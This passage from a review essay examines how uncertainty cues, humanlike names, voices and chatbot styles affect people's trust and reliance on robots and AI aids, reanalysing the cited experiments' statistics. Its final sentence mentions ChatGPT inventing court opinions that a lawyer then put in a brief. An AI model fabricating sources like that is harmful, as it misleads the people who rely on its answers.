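The researchers told only the informative group that SAM's tones expressed certainty and uncertainty, and had only these students practise until they could tell the two tones apart. Comparing the random and informative voices therefore also means comparing untrained and trained listeners.

The random group's ratings give some reason to think that the training mattered, even though people read tone of voice all the time. *From Delays to Densities* (2024), which reviews research on how speech conveys certainty, notes that listeners hear falling pitch as confident, and that the cues to confidence work the same way in synthetic speech. In the random group, every answer had one part in a questioning tone. If the students had taken it for doubt, they should have felt less confident in SAM's advice than the monotone group did. But over the first 16 ships, when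 they had had little time to learn to ignore the tone, their average confidence was 5.02, against 5.00 for the monotone group. Students rated only the advice they had accepted, so this is only a hint. A group that heard the informative voice without any explanation would have settled whether the training was needed.

The signal was also perfect. SAM's voice rose on every error and on no correct answer, so a student could have accepted and rejected answers flawlessly without looking at a single ship. In some cases the student could also have worked out the right answer from the voice, because there were only two classes and a doubtful "warship" meant a merchant vessel. Of SAM's 48 errors, 24 were of this kind. Together with the 48 correct answers, that made 72 of the 96 ships identifiable from the voice alone. A real system that could detect its own errors this well would correct them.

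Real systems are much less accurate at detecting their own errors. Suppose the voice rose on 80% of SAM's wrong answers and also on 20% of its right ones. Someone who relied only on the tone would have a d′ of 1.68, lower than that of the groups without any useful signal. The tone would have to be right about 85% of the time to match them. People could do better by considering the visibility and range along with the tone, but the experiment can't show how well they would do this, because its signal was perfect and they didn't need to.

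Research on imperfect signals is less encouraging. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), some participants worked with an AI that stated too much or too little confidence. With extra support for judging those statements, 76% recognised when the AI was underconfident, significantly more than without it. The support also reduced average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions from 5.2 to 4.4. Without such support, then, people can accept a misleading signal as accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedged answers made people less confident and less willing to accept advice, but no more accurate.

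### The same doubt without a human voice

SAM's answers also appeared on the screen, as an icon for the class and an arrow for the heading. A red border around the doubtful icon or arrow would have carried the same information as the rising tone. According to the model, it would have worked just as well, because any medium that communicates the chance of an error is useful. Carter and colleagues suggest that humanlike signals may have an advantage because people understand them without effort. Their experiment had no red border or similar signal, so it can't show whether the humanness of the voice added anything.

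They cite a shrugging cartoon character in a car as a humanlike cue that works because it conveys information. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed this symbol to drivers in a simulator when the automation was uncertain. Compared with a control group, these drivers had more time left before a collision when the automation failed, and they trusted the automation more. But the control group received no information about uncertainty, so the benefit could have come from the information, the cartoon or both.

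Plain displays help drivers too. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues describe a study by Helldin and colleagues that showed a car's uncertainty as a row of seven bars. Drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road than those without, but still took over faster when they had to. Kunze and colleagues tried an animated heart that beat faster as fog thickened, from 50 to 140 beats per minute. They chose a heart over a face because people find it hard to distinguish slight differences in facial expression, so a face is poorly suited to showing many levels of doubt. Compared with no display, the heart led to better-calibrated trust and safer takeovers, but it added to drivers' workload and interfered with their other task. The heart was shown with a number, so drivers could have read the number and ignored the heart.

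Okamura and Yamada (2020) directly compared four forms of warning in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. They had 116 people look for potholes with a simulated drone, either by using its automatic inspection or by checking the photographs themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time before a storm began and 50% during it. People who checked for themselves during the storm were right more than 80% of the time. When someone kept choosing the automatic inspection during the storm, the program gave one of the four warnings: cartoon eyes on a picture of the drone, a red warning sign, a falling tone or a line of text saying that the choice might not be a good idea. A fifth group got no warning.

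| Warning | Manual checks during the storm | d′ during the storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.38 |
| Cartoon eyes | 37% | 0.54 |
| Red sign | 37% | 0.52 |
| Falling tone | 42% | 0.61 |
| Text | 63% | 0.92 |

Here d′ measures how well the person and the drone together distinguished damaged road from undamaged road, so the figures aren't comparable with SAM's. The eyes and the sign did about equally well, as the model would predict, but those groups had 19 and 18 people, so the true difference could be as much as 0.4 in either direction. Only the text produced a significantly higher d′ than no warning, and it also led to significantly more manual checks than the eyes did. Clear wording seems to have mattered more than a face, and Okamura and Yamada point out that the text was the only warning that mentioned the user's choice.

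The behavior of the group with no warning is hard to explain with the model. They barely changed what they did, even though an indicator on the screen showed them throughout how reliable the automatic inspection was, and they could see and hear the storm. Like the students who looked at SAM's ships through fog, they had information about likely errors, but having it was not enough to make them adjust.

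The medium can also affect decisions when the information stays the same. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *Voicing Uncertainty*, gave 218 people forecasts of the night's lowest temperature and asked whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of a fictional budget, and leaving an icy road unsalted cost $3,000, so salting made financial sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. People who heard the forecast from a synthetic voice, which slowed down over its hedging words, took more risks and were more confident in their decisions than people who read the same words. Trust ratings were no higher for the voice, although an earlier study by the same group had found higher ratings for speech. Participants never learned the actual weather, so they could not correct for the voice's effect. The uncertainty was also about the weather, whereas SAM's tone concerned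 its own mistakes.

*Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues, 2024) studied how a robot's uncertainty is visualised and whether the robot embodies it. Both influence people's judgements, according to the summary in *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on how robots can express doubt through movement. That influence may be good or bad, but it suggests that the humanlike form of a signal can matter in its own right, and that the model's assumption that all media are equal is premature.

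Plain signals also have problems. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people adjusted their reliance to an AI's uncertainty better when they saw it as calibrated frequencies, but they still switched to wrong answers under all four formats tested. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with indicators of confidence or sources, including labels, percentages and cautious or confident wording. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answers were, and these effects vanished once people learned whether the answers were right. The study did not measure whether people acted on the answers.

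In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues also found that people interpreted percentages differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Users may need as much explanation of a percentage as of SAM's rising tone.

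## Robots presented as persons or machines, before and after a failure

Introducing a robot as a colleague called Paul is about the simplest way to make it more humanlike, since its looks and movements stay the same. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, Roesler (2023) tested whether such an introduction affects trust in an industrial robot, and how much of that trust remains after the robot makes a mistake.

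The 51 participants worked with a robot arm on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks, the shortest solution takes 15 moves. For each move, the robot pointed to the peg to take a disk from and then to the peg to put it on, and the participant moved the disk. Participants also had a printed list of the correct moves and had to press a mock emergency button if the robot departed from it.

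Some participants read that the robot was a colleague named Paul with humanlike characteristics, while others read that it was a tool, the PR-5, with some technical specifications. The robot guided everyone through three puzzles without a mistake, then gave one wrong instruction in the next set. In one version, it told the participant to put a larger disk on a smaller one, which breaks the rules. In the other, it pointed to a wrong peg but broke no rule. Roesler expected people to find the second failure easier to understand, because a person might make the same slip, and to forgive it more readily in Paul. But Roesler also expected people to trust Paul less overall, because a human introduction might clash with the robot's factory-machine look.

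On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust fell from 84.75 before the failure to 64.31 after it, and perceived reliability fell from 93.51 to 66.16. The description had no significant effect on either rating, before or after the failure, and neither did the type of failure.

The falls are very large for one mistake. If the wrong instruction came on the 50th move, the robot had been right 98% of the time. By the formula used earlier for the number-guessing advisers, a user who initially expected 93% accuracy would lower their estimate by less than 2 points after that error. If the user counted whole puzzles instead of moves, with three right and then one wrong, they would lower it by about 7 points. Participants lowered their reliability ratings by 27 points. They may have thought that a programmed machine that makes an error once will keep making it, which would be a sensible reason for a large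 fall. Their reliability ratings also varied much more after the failure, with the standard deviation rising from 9 to 24.

### How large an effect 51 people could reveal

Roesler had planned a larger sample but ran out of time, and warns that statistical power was limited. The published test of the fall in trust, F(1,47) = 40.73, implies that the size of the fall varied across participants with a standard deviation of about 23 points. Assuming groups of equal size, one can calculate from that figure how large each effect had to be for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

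| Effect on the 0–100 trust rating | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Trust falls after the failure | 9 points |
| The description changes the size of the fall | 18 points |
| The type of failure changes the description's effect on the fall | 37 points |

Meeting the second threshold would require trust to fall by about 11 points for Paul and 29 for the PR-5. If the description had changed the fall by 10 points, half its average size, Roesler would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. The experiment could not realistically test the prediction in the last row, that people would forgive Paul's understandable mistakes in particular, because the effect would have to be nearly twice the average fall.

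The description also failed to make the robot seem more human. Participants rated Paul and the PR-5 about equally humanlike (p = .73), and were about equally likely to say that they could have made the two kinds of mistake themselves (p = .34). Students in the ship-recognition experiment had similarly rated the robot's face and the camera eye about equally humanlike. So a short written introduction had no large effect on general trust, but we learn much less from this experiment about what would happen if people really did think of a robot as a colleague.

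### The facets of trust that changed

After the failure, participants also answered a 16-item trust questionnaire with four scales, each scored from 1 to 4. The performance and utility scales showed no significant differences. On the transparency scale, which measures how clear the robot's workings seem, Paul scored 3.02 and the PR-5 scored 2.59 (p = .011). Scores on the purpose scale, which covers the motives and goodwill that people attribute to the robot, averaged 3.38 after the mistake that broke no rule and 3.05 after the one that did (p = .016).

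The results behind the paper's title are rather fragile. Roesler ran twelve tests, checking four scales for effects of the description, the failure and their combination. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result and a 12% chance of two or more. Neither p-value meets the threshold of about .004 that a strict correction for twelve tests requires. The study again had little chance of detecting combined effects. On the transparency scale, the type of failure would have had to change the gap between Paul and the PR-5 by about 0.9 points, when the gap itself was 0.43.

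Roesler suggests that a humanlike description makes an unfamiliar machine feel easier to understand by calling up familiar ideas about how people behave. But participants rated Paul as no more human than the PR-5, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The technical specifications may instead have made the PR-5 seem harder to understand.

The transparency result, if real, is concerning because both robots worked the same way and Paul's users understood no more than the others. Carter and colleagues argue that people use an aid well when they can predict its errors. Someone who wrongly believes they understand a robot may be confident in bad predictions, even if they don't trust it more in general.

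### The limits of a single failure

Roesler's design tests trust resilience but can't test sensitivity to reliability, because every participant worked with a robot that was perfect until it made one mistake. To test sensitivity, some people would need to work with a robot that is wrong once in 100 moves and others with one that is wrong once in 20, for long enough to learn the difference.

A first error on the 50th move does little to distinguish those two robots. Its probability is 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.6%, for the better robot and 0.95⁴⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.4%, for the worse one. Even a user whose trust followed the evidence perfectly would have little reason to trust one more than the other. The fall in trust after the error therefore can't show whether people would come to trust the better robot more, or whether calling it Paul would make them slower to do so.

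The size of the first drop in trust also can't be used to predict how trust will change after later failures. A friendly introduction might reduce the drop after a robot's first mistake but make no difference by the tenth. It might also have no effect at first but leave people too patient with a robot that keeps failing.

Everyone in the experiment saw the robot fail, so no comparison group shows how ratings would have changed if it had kept working. The failure is by far the most likely cause of such a large fall, but boredom or answering the same questions again could explain some of it. Participants gave their last ratings straight after the failure, so nobody knows whether trust in Paul would have recovered sooner, as the usual argument for resilience requires.

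Pressing the emergency button ensured that participants noticed the error, whereas in de Visser and colleagues' experiments trust might have held up because people missed the mistakes. But the experiment does not measure reliance on bad advice, because participants had the right answer in front of them and instructions to stop the robot when it was wrong.

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, used a design that avoids some of these problems. They placed periods of low reliability at different points in the session, which helps separate the effect of a drop from the effect of time. They also recorded when people switched the robot's autonomy mode. Drops in reliability changed both trust and switching, though trust was tied more closely to people's own actions than to the robot's performance. Running the same sessions with a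 robot called Paul and a robot called PR-5 would show whether the name changes how people respond as the robot's reliability falls and recovers.

*Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos and colleagues, 2021) tests sensitivity more directly by varying both a robot's competence and its humanlike design. People trusted the competent robot more, and the design did not significantly change how much competence mattered. However, the link between perceived competence and trustworthiness did vary with how humanlike people *perceived* the robot to be. The researchers did not assign those perceptions, so this result can't show that a humanlike design causes people to weigh competence differently. The study also measured trust through ratings, not decisions to follow advice.

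### Four robots and a timed maths quiz

In *Effects of Anthropomorphism and Accountability on Trust in Human Robot Interaction* (Natarajan and Gombolay, 2020), participants had reason to rely on a robot because it gave them hints during a timed maths quiz. They worked with a physical or virtual version of Pepper or Nao, which are small humanoids, Sawyer, a factory arm with a screen for a face, or Kuri, a wheeled home robot. According to *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025), the robots either were always correct, admitted their mistakes apologetically, blamed the user or were indifferent.

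This design varies the robot's reliability as well as how it behaves after an error. Comparing the robot that was always correct with the others tests how people respond to errors. Comparing the others with each other tests what a robot should do after an error, provided they were wrong equally often. If trust differed less between the faultless and fallible robots for Pepper than for Sawyer, that would suggest that a humanlike body makes people less sensitive to reliability.

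Alipour and colleagues report as the main result that humanlike features such as gestures, voice and expressiveness significantly enhanced trust in general. Maehigashi and Yamada describe the finding more cautiously, as a positive correlation between how humanlike people thought the robot was and how much they trusted it. Such a correlation does not by itself show that humanlike features increase trust, because people who like a robot may rate it as both more humanlike and more trustworthy, whatever its body looks like.

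Natarajan and Gombolay's work is also one of two sources that *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2023) cites for the claim that people who place more trust in an agent often depend on it more. The correlation between humanlikeness and trust and the correlation between trust and dependence don't together show that people depend more on humanlike robots. If both were 0.4, the correlation between humanlikeness and dependence could be anywhere from −0.68 to 1.

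Even a positive correlation with dependence would not show that people followed wrong hints more often. Showing this would require separate counts of the right and wrong hints that people accepted from Pepper and from Sawyer. So this experiment is evidence that humanlikeness and trust go together, but not evidence of overreliance.

In a preliminary 2023 study, Natarajan and colleagues had 36 people play the code-breaking game Mastermind with suggestions from a robot, and counted poor suggestions accepted separately from good suggestions rejected. When the robot explained which features had mattered to its suggestion, strong players made fewer errors of both kinds, while weaker players improved only by rejecting fewer good suggestions. The study varied the robot's explanations but not how humanlike it was.

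The same paper says earlier research showed that a robot's embodiment can help novices rely on it appropriately. It cites Pak and colleagues' diabetes experiment, which used a phone app with a doctor's photograph, not a robot. The experiment's published results also can't show whether people relied on the app appropriately.

### A human name and a human body

A robot's body stays in view, whereas people read a description once and may soon forget it. Unlike a name, a body can also look wrong. The "uncanny valley" is the idea that people find a machine eerie when it looks almost but not quite human. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of this effect and trust. Many found that eeriness reduced trust and others found no significant effect, but most of the studies used still images or hypothetical scenarios, so they are weak evidence of how people rely on a working robot.

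Roesler notes that humanlikeness lowered trust in earlier industrial experiments, which changed a robot's description and appearance together, and suggests that appearance was mainly responsible. Kopp and colleagues found that a humanlike description alone raised trust, but only when people also read that the relationship was cooperative. Their participants never met a real robot. Roesler also cites a meta-analysis in which humanlike context, such as a description, had no significant effect on ratings or behaviour.

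However, a humanlike body does not always reduce trust in industrial settings. In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Trust in an Industrial Human-Robot Interaction*, Schreiter, Morillo-Mendez and colleagues (2022) put a humanlike robot on top of a driverless vehicle as a mock driver. People who met the vehicle in a narrow corridor reported more trust in it when the mock driver was there. A driver makes sense on a vehicle, so the mismatch that Roesler worried about may have been smaller. But the vehicle gave no advice, so the result can't show whether the extra trust would lead anyone to follow bad advice.

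*Blind Trust* (Vattheuer, Baecker and colleagues, 2020) found that people trusted a public kiosk more when it was humanoid, and that functional errors then reduced their trust less. This result and Roesler's don't show that a humanlike body protects trust better than a humanlike description, because Roesler's experiment could probably have detected only a very large effect. A direct comparison would need a humanoid robot and a plain one, each introduced as Paul to some people and as the PR-5 to others.

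A robot's physical presence is separate from its humanlike appearance, because a virtual robot can look just as human as a real one. The first experiment of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* compared a humanlike robot in the room with a virtual version of it. Both gave random advice on whether targets were threats, and they influenced people's decisions equally. The researchers think the robot's very humanlike manner may have masked any effect of its physical presence. Both versions had more influence on people who thought the robot was intelligent.

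## Language models that speak like a person

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from huge amounts of text. Their answers read as if a person had written them, whereas Roesler's factory robot needed a name and a description to suggest a person, and Pak and colleagues' diabetes app needed a photograph. With small changes of wording, experimenters can make a language model's answers sound warmer, more personal or less sure without altering the facts in them.

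### Personal and impersonal doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 online workers in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Of these, 290 saw answers from "AI System A", a fictional search engine built on a language model, and 114 worked without it. Everyone could search the web. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong, so the 50% reliability doesn't measure how often Copilot was right in general.

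One group saw answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The hedges appeared on randomly chosen questions, so unlike the rising tone of the ship-recognition aid, they did not indicate which answers were wrong.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Used own web search |
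|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | 92.9% |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 19.1% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 27.0% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 23.2% |

The percentages are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between people and questions, so they can differ from the raw shares. For the group without the AI, "agreed" means people happened to reach the same answer.

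People who saw the AI express doubt in the first person agreed with it significantly less often and got significantly more questions right than people who saw plain answers. Impersonal doubt also reduced agreement and increased accuracy, but not significantly. The group without the AI did best, which isn't surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

Kim and colleagues also analyzed the AI's right and wrong answers separately. When the AI was right, people who saw its plain answers were correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for people who didn't see them. When it was wrong, they were correct only 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7%, so they gave the AI's wrong answer nearly twice as often as people who never saw it.

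The researchers conclude that first-person wording ("I'm not sure") matters, because only that wording had significant effects compared with plain answers. But when they compared the first-person and impersonal wordings with each other, neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly. Within each group, impersonal doubt lowered agreement more, from 84.7% on answers without doubt to 70.9% on answers with it, while first-person doubt lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%. The clearest difference between the wordings was in people's desire to use the system, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person doubt and 3.36 with impersonal doubt. People may have taken "I'm not sure" as an admission of weakness, since 21% of those who saw it attributed the doubt to the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal doubt.

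Saying "I'm not sure" also didn't make the system seem more humanlike. All three groups that used the system rated it close to 3 out of 5. The experiment is useful evidence about expressions of doubt but a weak test of whether sounding like a person changes reliance.

### More caution or better judgement

People can't use randomly placed hedges to work out which answers are wrong, but the hedges might prompt them to check. We can use the estimates for right and wrong answers to roughly calculate d′, which measures how well people tell the two apart.

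| Type of doubt | AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Without hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First person | With hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal | Without hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal | With hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

People rejected more of the hedged answers, both right and wrong, but got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The hedges seem to have made people more cautious.

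On answers without a hedge, the first-person group had a d′ of 1.26, compared with about 0.76 for the group with plain answers. The AI's occasional expressions of doubt may have led people to examine all of its answers more closely. But the analysis was exploratory, the two figures come from separate statistical models, and each group had only about 100 people answering eight questions.

Whether extra caution helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. The first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. With an AI that is right half the time, the average gain is 2.7 points. If the same two effects held for a better AI, the gain would disappear at about 74% reliability, and at 90% the hedge would lower accuracy by 1.9 points. The gain from the impersonal hedge would disappear at about 57%. These estimates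 are uncertain, but a random hedge that helped in this experiment could do harm in a more reliable product.

Kim and colleagues collected their data in September 2023, and research since then has not clearly confirmed the gain in accuracy. The work on hedged answers mentioned with the ship-recognition aid found no such gain, as one would expect if hedging mostly makes people cautious and the aid is right often enough that caution causes as many errors as it prevents. Warren and colleagues' confidence indicators had only small effects on how accurate chatbot answers seemed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed a wider range of interventions and counted seven studies in which the interventions improved appropriate reliance, five in which they made it worse and six with no explicit effect.

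How much people rely on an answer depends on its wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Every percentage in the paper's list of phrases is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance. Most of the phrases use "I", so the list can't show whether the first person matters.

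Reliance fell much further there than in the medical experiment, where people still agreed with 73% of the answers hedged in the first person. This may be partly because the medical questions required a yes or a no, so even people who never saw the AI's answers matched them 58% of the time.

### A synthetic voice and the word "I"

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested two more plainly humanlike cues. They randomly assigned 2,165 US adults to one of four versions of a simulated language model. Two versions showed only text, and two also read the answers aloud in a synthetic female voice. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Participants clicked through 20 prepared questions about medications, health, careers, travel and cooking, and the answers were otherwise the same for everyone.

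The voice made the system seem slightly more humanlike, by about 0.7 points on a scale that runs to 25, and led people to rate the answers as more accurate. It had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the system overall, how risky they thought an error would be, or whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere.

The word "I" had no overall effect on any of these ratings, or on how humanlike the system seemed. People may have stopped reading a phrase that opened every answer. With "I", people rated answers about medications as more accurate and less risky, but answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues advise designers to consider alternatives to "I" because of the medication result, but the opposite result for careers makes that advice hard to apply generally. They describe their explanations for the two results as speculation.

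*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested the same cues on 1,530 people from four generations. According to the summary from Google Research, the voice again raised perceived accuracy, by a similar amount in every generation, and "I" again had no general effect. The result for the voice looks fairly dependable, although the later paper does not independently confirm it if the two samples overlap.

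It is less clear whether the voice made people trust the answers too much. The experimenters did not vary accuracy, so a higher rating could have been closer to the truth or further from it. Participants also never had to act on an answer. The road-salting experiment by Stokes and colleagues is better evidence that a synthetic voice can change decisions, since people took more risks after hearing a forecast than after reading it.

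### A friendlier chatbot in six countries

The largest of these experiments measured behaviour as well as ratings. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with the language model GPT-4o for about four minutes (*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 2025). Nearly 68% found it somewhat or completely humanlike, although its instructions prevented it from claiming human characteristics. When asked what made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its grasp of their point of view and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul.

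The researchers then ran an experiment with 2,400 other people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the US. They varied two groups of cues in a chatbot. The first group was a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language and replies of varying speed and length. The second was warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and a style that adapted to the user's. Each participant's chatbot had both groups, one or neither, and everyone knew it was a language model.

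The chatbot scored 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale of humanlikeness with both groups of cues than with neither (95% interval 0.25 to 0.52). People also sent it more messages, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they did not find it more intelligent or competent, and they did not trust it with more money. In a game where they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, the averages for the most and least humanlike versions were almost identical. With about 600 people per version, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −0.11 to +0.12 standard deviations, so any effect is probably small.

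This is much stronger evidence of no effect than most of the null results from robots and avatars, but it concerns a different kind of trust from the kind a user needs to follow advice. The conversations were about everyday subjects such as food preferences, where the chatbot had little opportunity to be wrong. A person who gives points to a chatbot is relying on what it will do with them, and someone could be confident about that while doubting its medical knowledge, or the reverse.

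Schimmelpfennig and colleagues emphasise that the effects differed between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design increased self-reported trust and the wish to use AI again. In Japan, the version with the name, emoji and informal style but not the added warmth reduced both. These differences may be real, but the researchers compared three humanlike versions with the plain chatbot on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If no version had any effect, about five would still be significant at the usual 5% level. Each country had only about 100 people per version, so each comparison had a margin of error of almost 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers call these analyses exploratory in their results section, but their abstract describes the effects as "culturally contingent" without qualification.

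### Users' own impressions of humanlikeness

These experiments randomly assigned people to the voice or the friendly chatbot, so a difference in trust between the groups must come from the cue or from chance. In many other papers, users rate how humanlike a system seems, and those who give higher ratings also trust it more. As with Natarajan and Gombolay's robots, such a correlation can't show that humanlikeness causes trust, and part of it may come from people who give high ratings whatever the question.

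In their 2024 study, Cohn and colleagues assigned the voice at random, and it did not change how trustworthy participants rated the system. But participants who scored the system as more humanlike also rated it as far more trustworthy, with a test statistic above 23, where anything beyond about 2 is significant. The humanlikeness score was the sum of five ratings, one of which was competence. People can be expected to trust a system they see as competent, so part of the correlation comes from including competence in the score.

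In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 participants asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings and received a recommendation. The researchers randomly varied the adviser's picture (a computer or a photograph of a man), name ("bot#156" or "David") and style of conversation (machinelike or humanlike), which made eight versions. Participants then rated how humanlike the adviser was, how risky the recommended investment seemed, and how much they trusted the adviser's competence and reliability (cognitive trust) and its warmth and goodwill (affective trust).

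People's cognitive and affective trust did not differ significantly across the eight versions. Their ratings of humanlikeness did, but the version accounted for only 1.6% of the variation. Conversational style had the clearest effect on these ratings, the photograph had a borderline effect, and the name had none. But the ratings themselves correlated with both cognitive trust (0.39) and affective trust (0.59), and Reani and colleagues based their main analysis on them.

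They defend this choice by pointing out that two people can see the same interface and find it humanlike to different degrees. That is true, but those people will also differ in other ways. In the study's data, participants who claimed more financial knowledge also found the chatbot more humanlike (correlation 0.26). Knowing about finance is no obvious reason to see a chatbot as humanlike, but a general tendency to give high ratings would explain the correlation. The same tendency would also make humanlikeness and trust correlate.

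The lack of a difference in trust between the eight versions is not strong evidence against an effect either, because the cues were too weak to show whether a truly humanlike adviser would win more trust. The published correlations imply that a person who rated the adviser one point more humanlike on the seven-point scale would report about 0.2 points more cognitive trust and 0.4 points more affective trust. The fully humanlike version scored only 0.57 points higher for humanlikeness than the fully machinelike one. Even if impressions of humanlikeness caused the whole correlation, that difference would raise cognitive trust by only about 0.12 points and affective trust by about 0.24. Both are within the margins of error, which are roughly 0.19 and 0.25 points with about 157 people per version.

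The paper's abstract states that anthropomorphism indirectly reduces perceived risk by increasing both cognitive and affective trust, but the regressions support this only for cognitive trust. People with more cognitive trust saw less risk, while those with more affective trust saw slightly more. Overall, people who found the adviser more humanlike thought the investment slightly riskier (correlation 0.10). Participants answered all these questions in one sitting after the conversation, so the data can't show which judgement came first. The study also did not vary the quality of the recommendation or record whether anyone would take it.

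Seeming humanlike can also mean several things. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes a capacity for experience, such as emotions and consciousness, from intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. Only intelligence gives a user much reason to expect correct answers. Someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings might like it, pity it or hesitate to contradict it without thinking it knows the right dose of a drug.

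People seem to judge a language model's competence separately from its humanlikeness. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) surveyed 529 people, who rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below everything except robots for experience. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 interactions with language models. Perceived competence predicted trust but not how humanlike the model seemed, while warmth and an apparent understanding of the user's thoughts predicted both. The cross-country experiment fits this pattern, since its cues made the chatbot seem more human but no more competent, and trust stayed the same. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust did not change because perceived competence did not, but they did not vary perceived competence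 to test this.

To test whether attributing a mind to a model changes people's reliance on it, researchers would have to change the attribution itself, which is not always easy. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that the way a model is introduced can change what people attribute to it. But when Stone gave people news stories that described language models in either humanlike or computational terms, their beliefs about the models' minds did not change.

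### Crossing style with accuracy

None of these experiments can show whether a humanlike style makes people respond less to a model's reliability. Kim and colleagues included right and wrong answers, but their AI was right half the time for every participant. Cohn, Schimmelpfennig, Reani and their respective colleagues did not vary accuracy at all.

*Is Your Co-Worker Human Enough to Trust?* (Talay) describes a planned doctoral project at Leeds University Business School that would vary both how humanlike an AI assistant is and how reliable it is. Participants would act as recruiters and assess job candidates with the assistant.

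The assistant will either have a humanlike avatar or look like a basic chatbot, and its accuracy will be either high or lower. Talay will record trust ratings, how often people comply with the assistant, how fast they decide, and signs of stress in their skin and heartbeat. The project description gives expected contributions but no results.

The design could show whether trust in a humanlike assistant follows its reliability, but Talay would need to extend the analysis. In the planned model, accuracy and appearance each affect trust, trust affects behaviour, and only the user's gender can alter these effects. The analysis would also need to test whether accuracy matters less when the assistant has an avatar, and to count separately the good and bad recommendations that people accept. The study would need enough participants to detect an interaction, which may be difficult because each must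 wear sensors.

An older experiment shows why humanlikeness and reliability are worth testing together. In a 2018 study by Torre and colleagues, described by Cohn and colleagues, people invested money with a system that spoke in different synthetic accents. They invested more when it had a standard southern English accent than a regional one such as Liverpool's, but only if the system was giving them good returns. The favoured accent therefore made investment depend more on performance, whereas critics of humanlike design fear that it makes trust depend less on performance. However, all of the voices sounded human, so the study compared accents rather than degrees of humanlikeness.

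### Fluent answers, rare errors and missing feedback

Even a user who cares a lot about reliability may be unable to learn how reliable a language model is. Learning an aid's reliability was fairly easy in most of the laboratory tasks. The diabetes app and the ship-recognition aid, for example, were both often wrong, and participants found out right after each answer whether it was correct.

Errors in fluent text are hard to see. In Kulms and Kopp's puzzle, a bad suggestion left a hole in the board, but a language model's wrong answer can be as well written as a right one. People usually have to check separately to find the error, and having a ready answer makes them less inclined to check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people without the AI used their own web search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's plain answers. Kim and colleagues also mention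 a lawyer who in 2023 included court opinions invented by ChatGPT in a legal brief.

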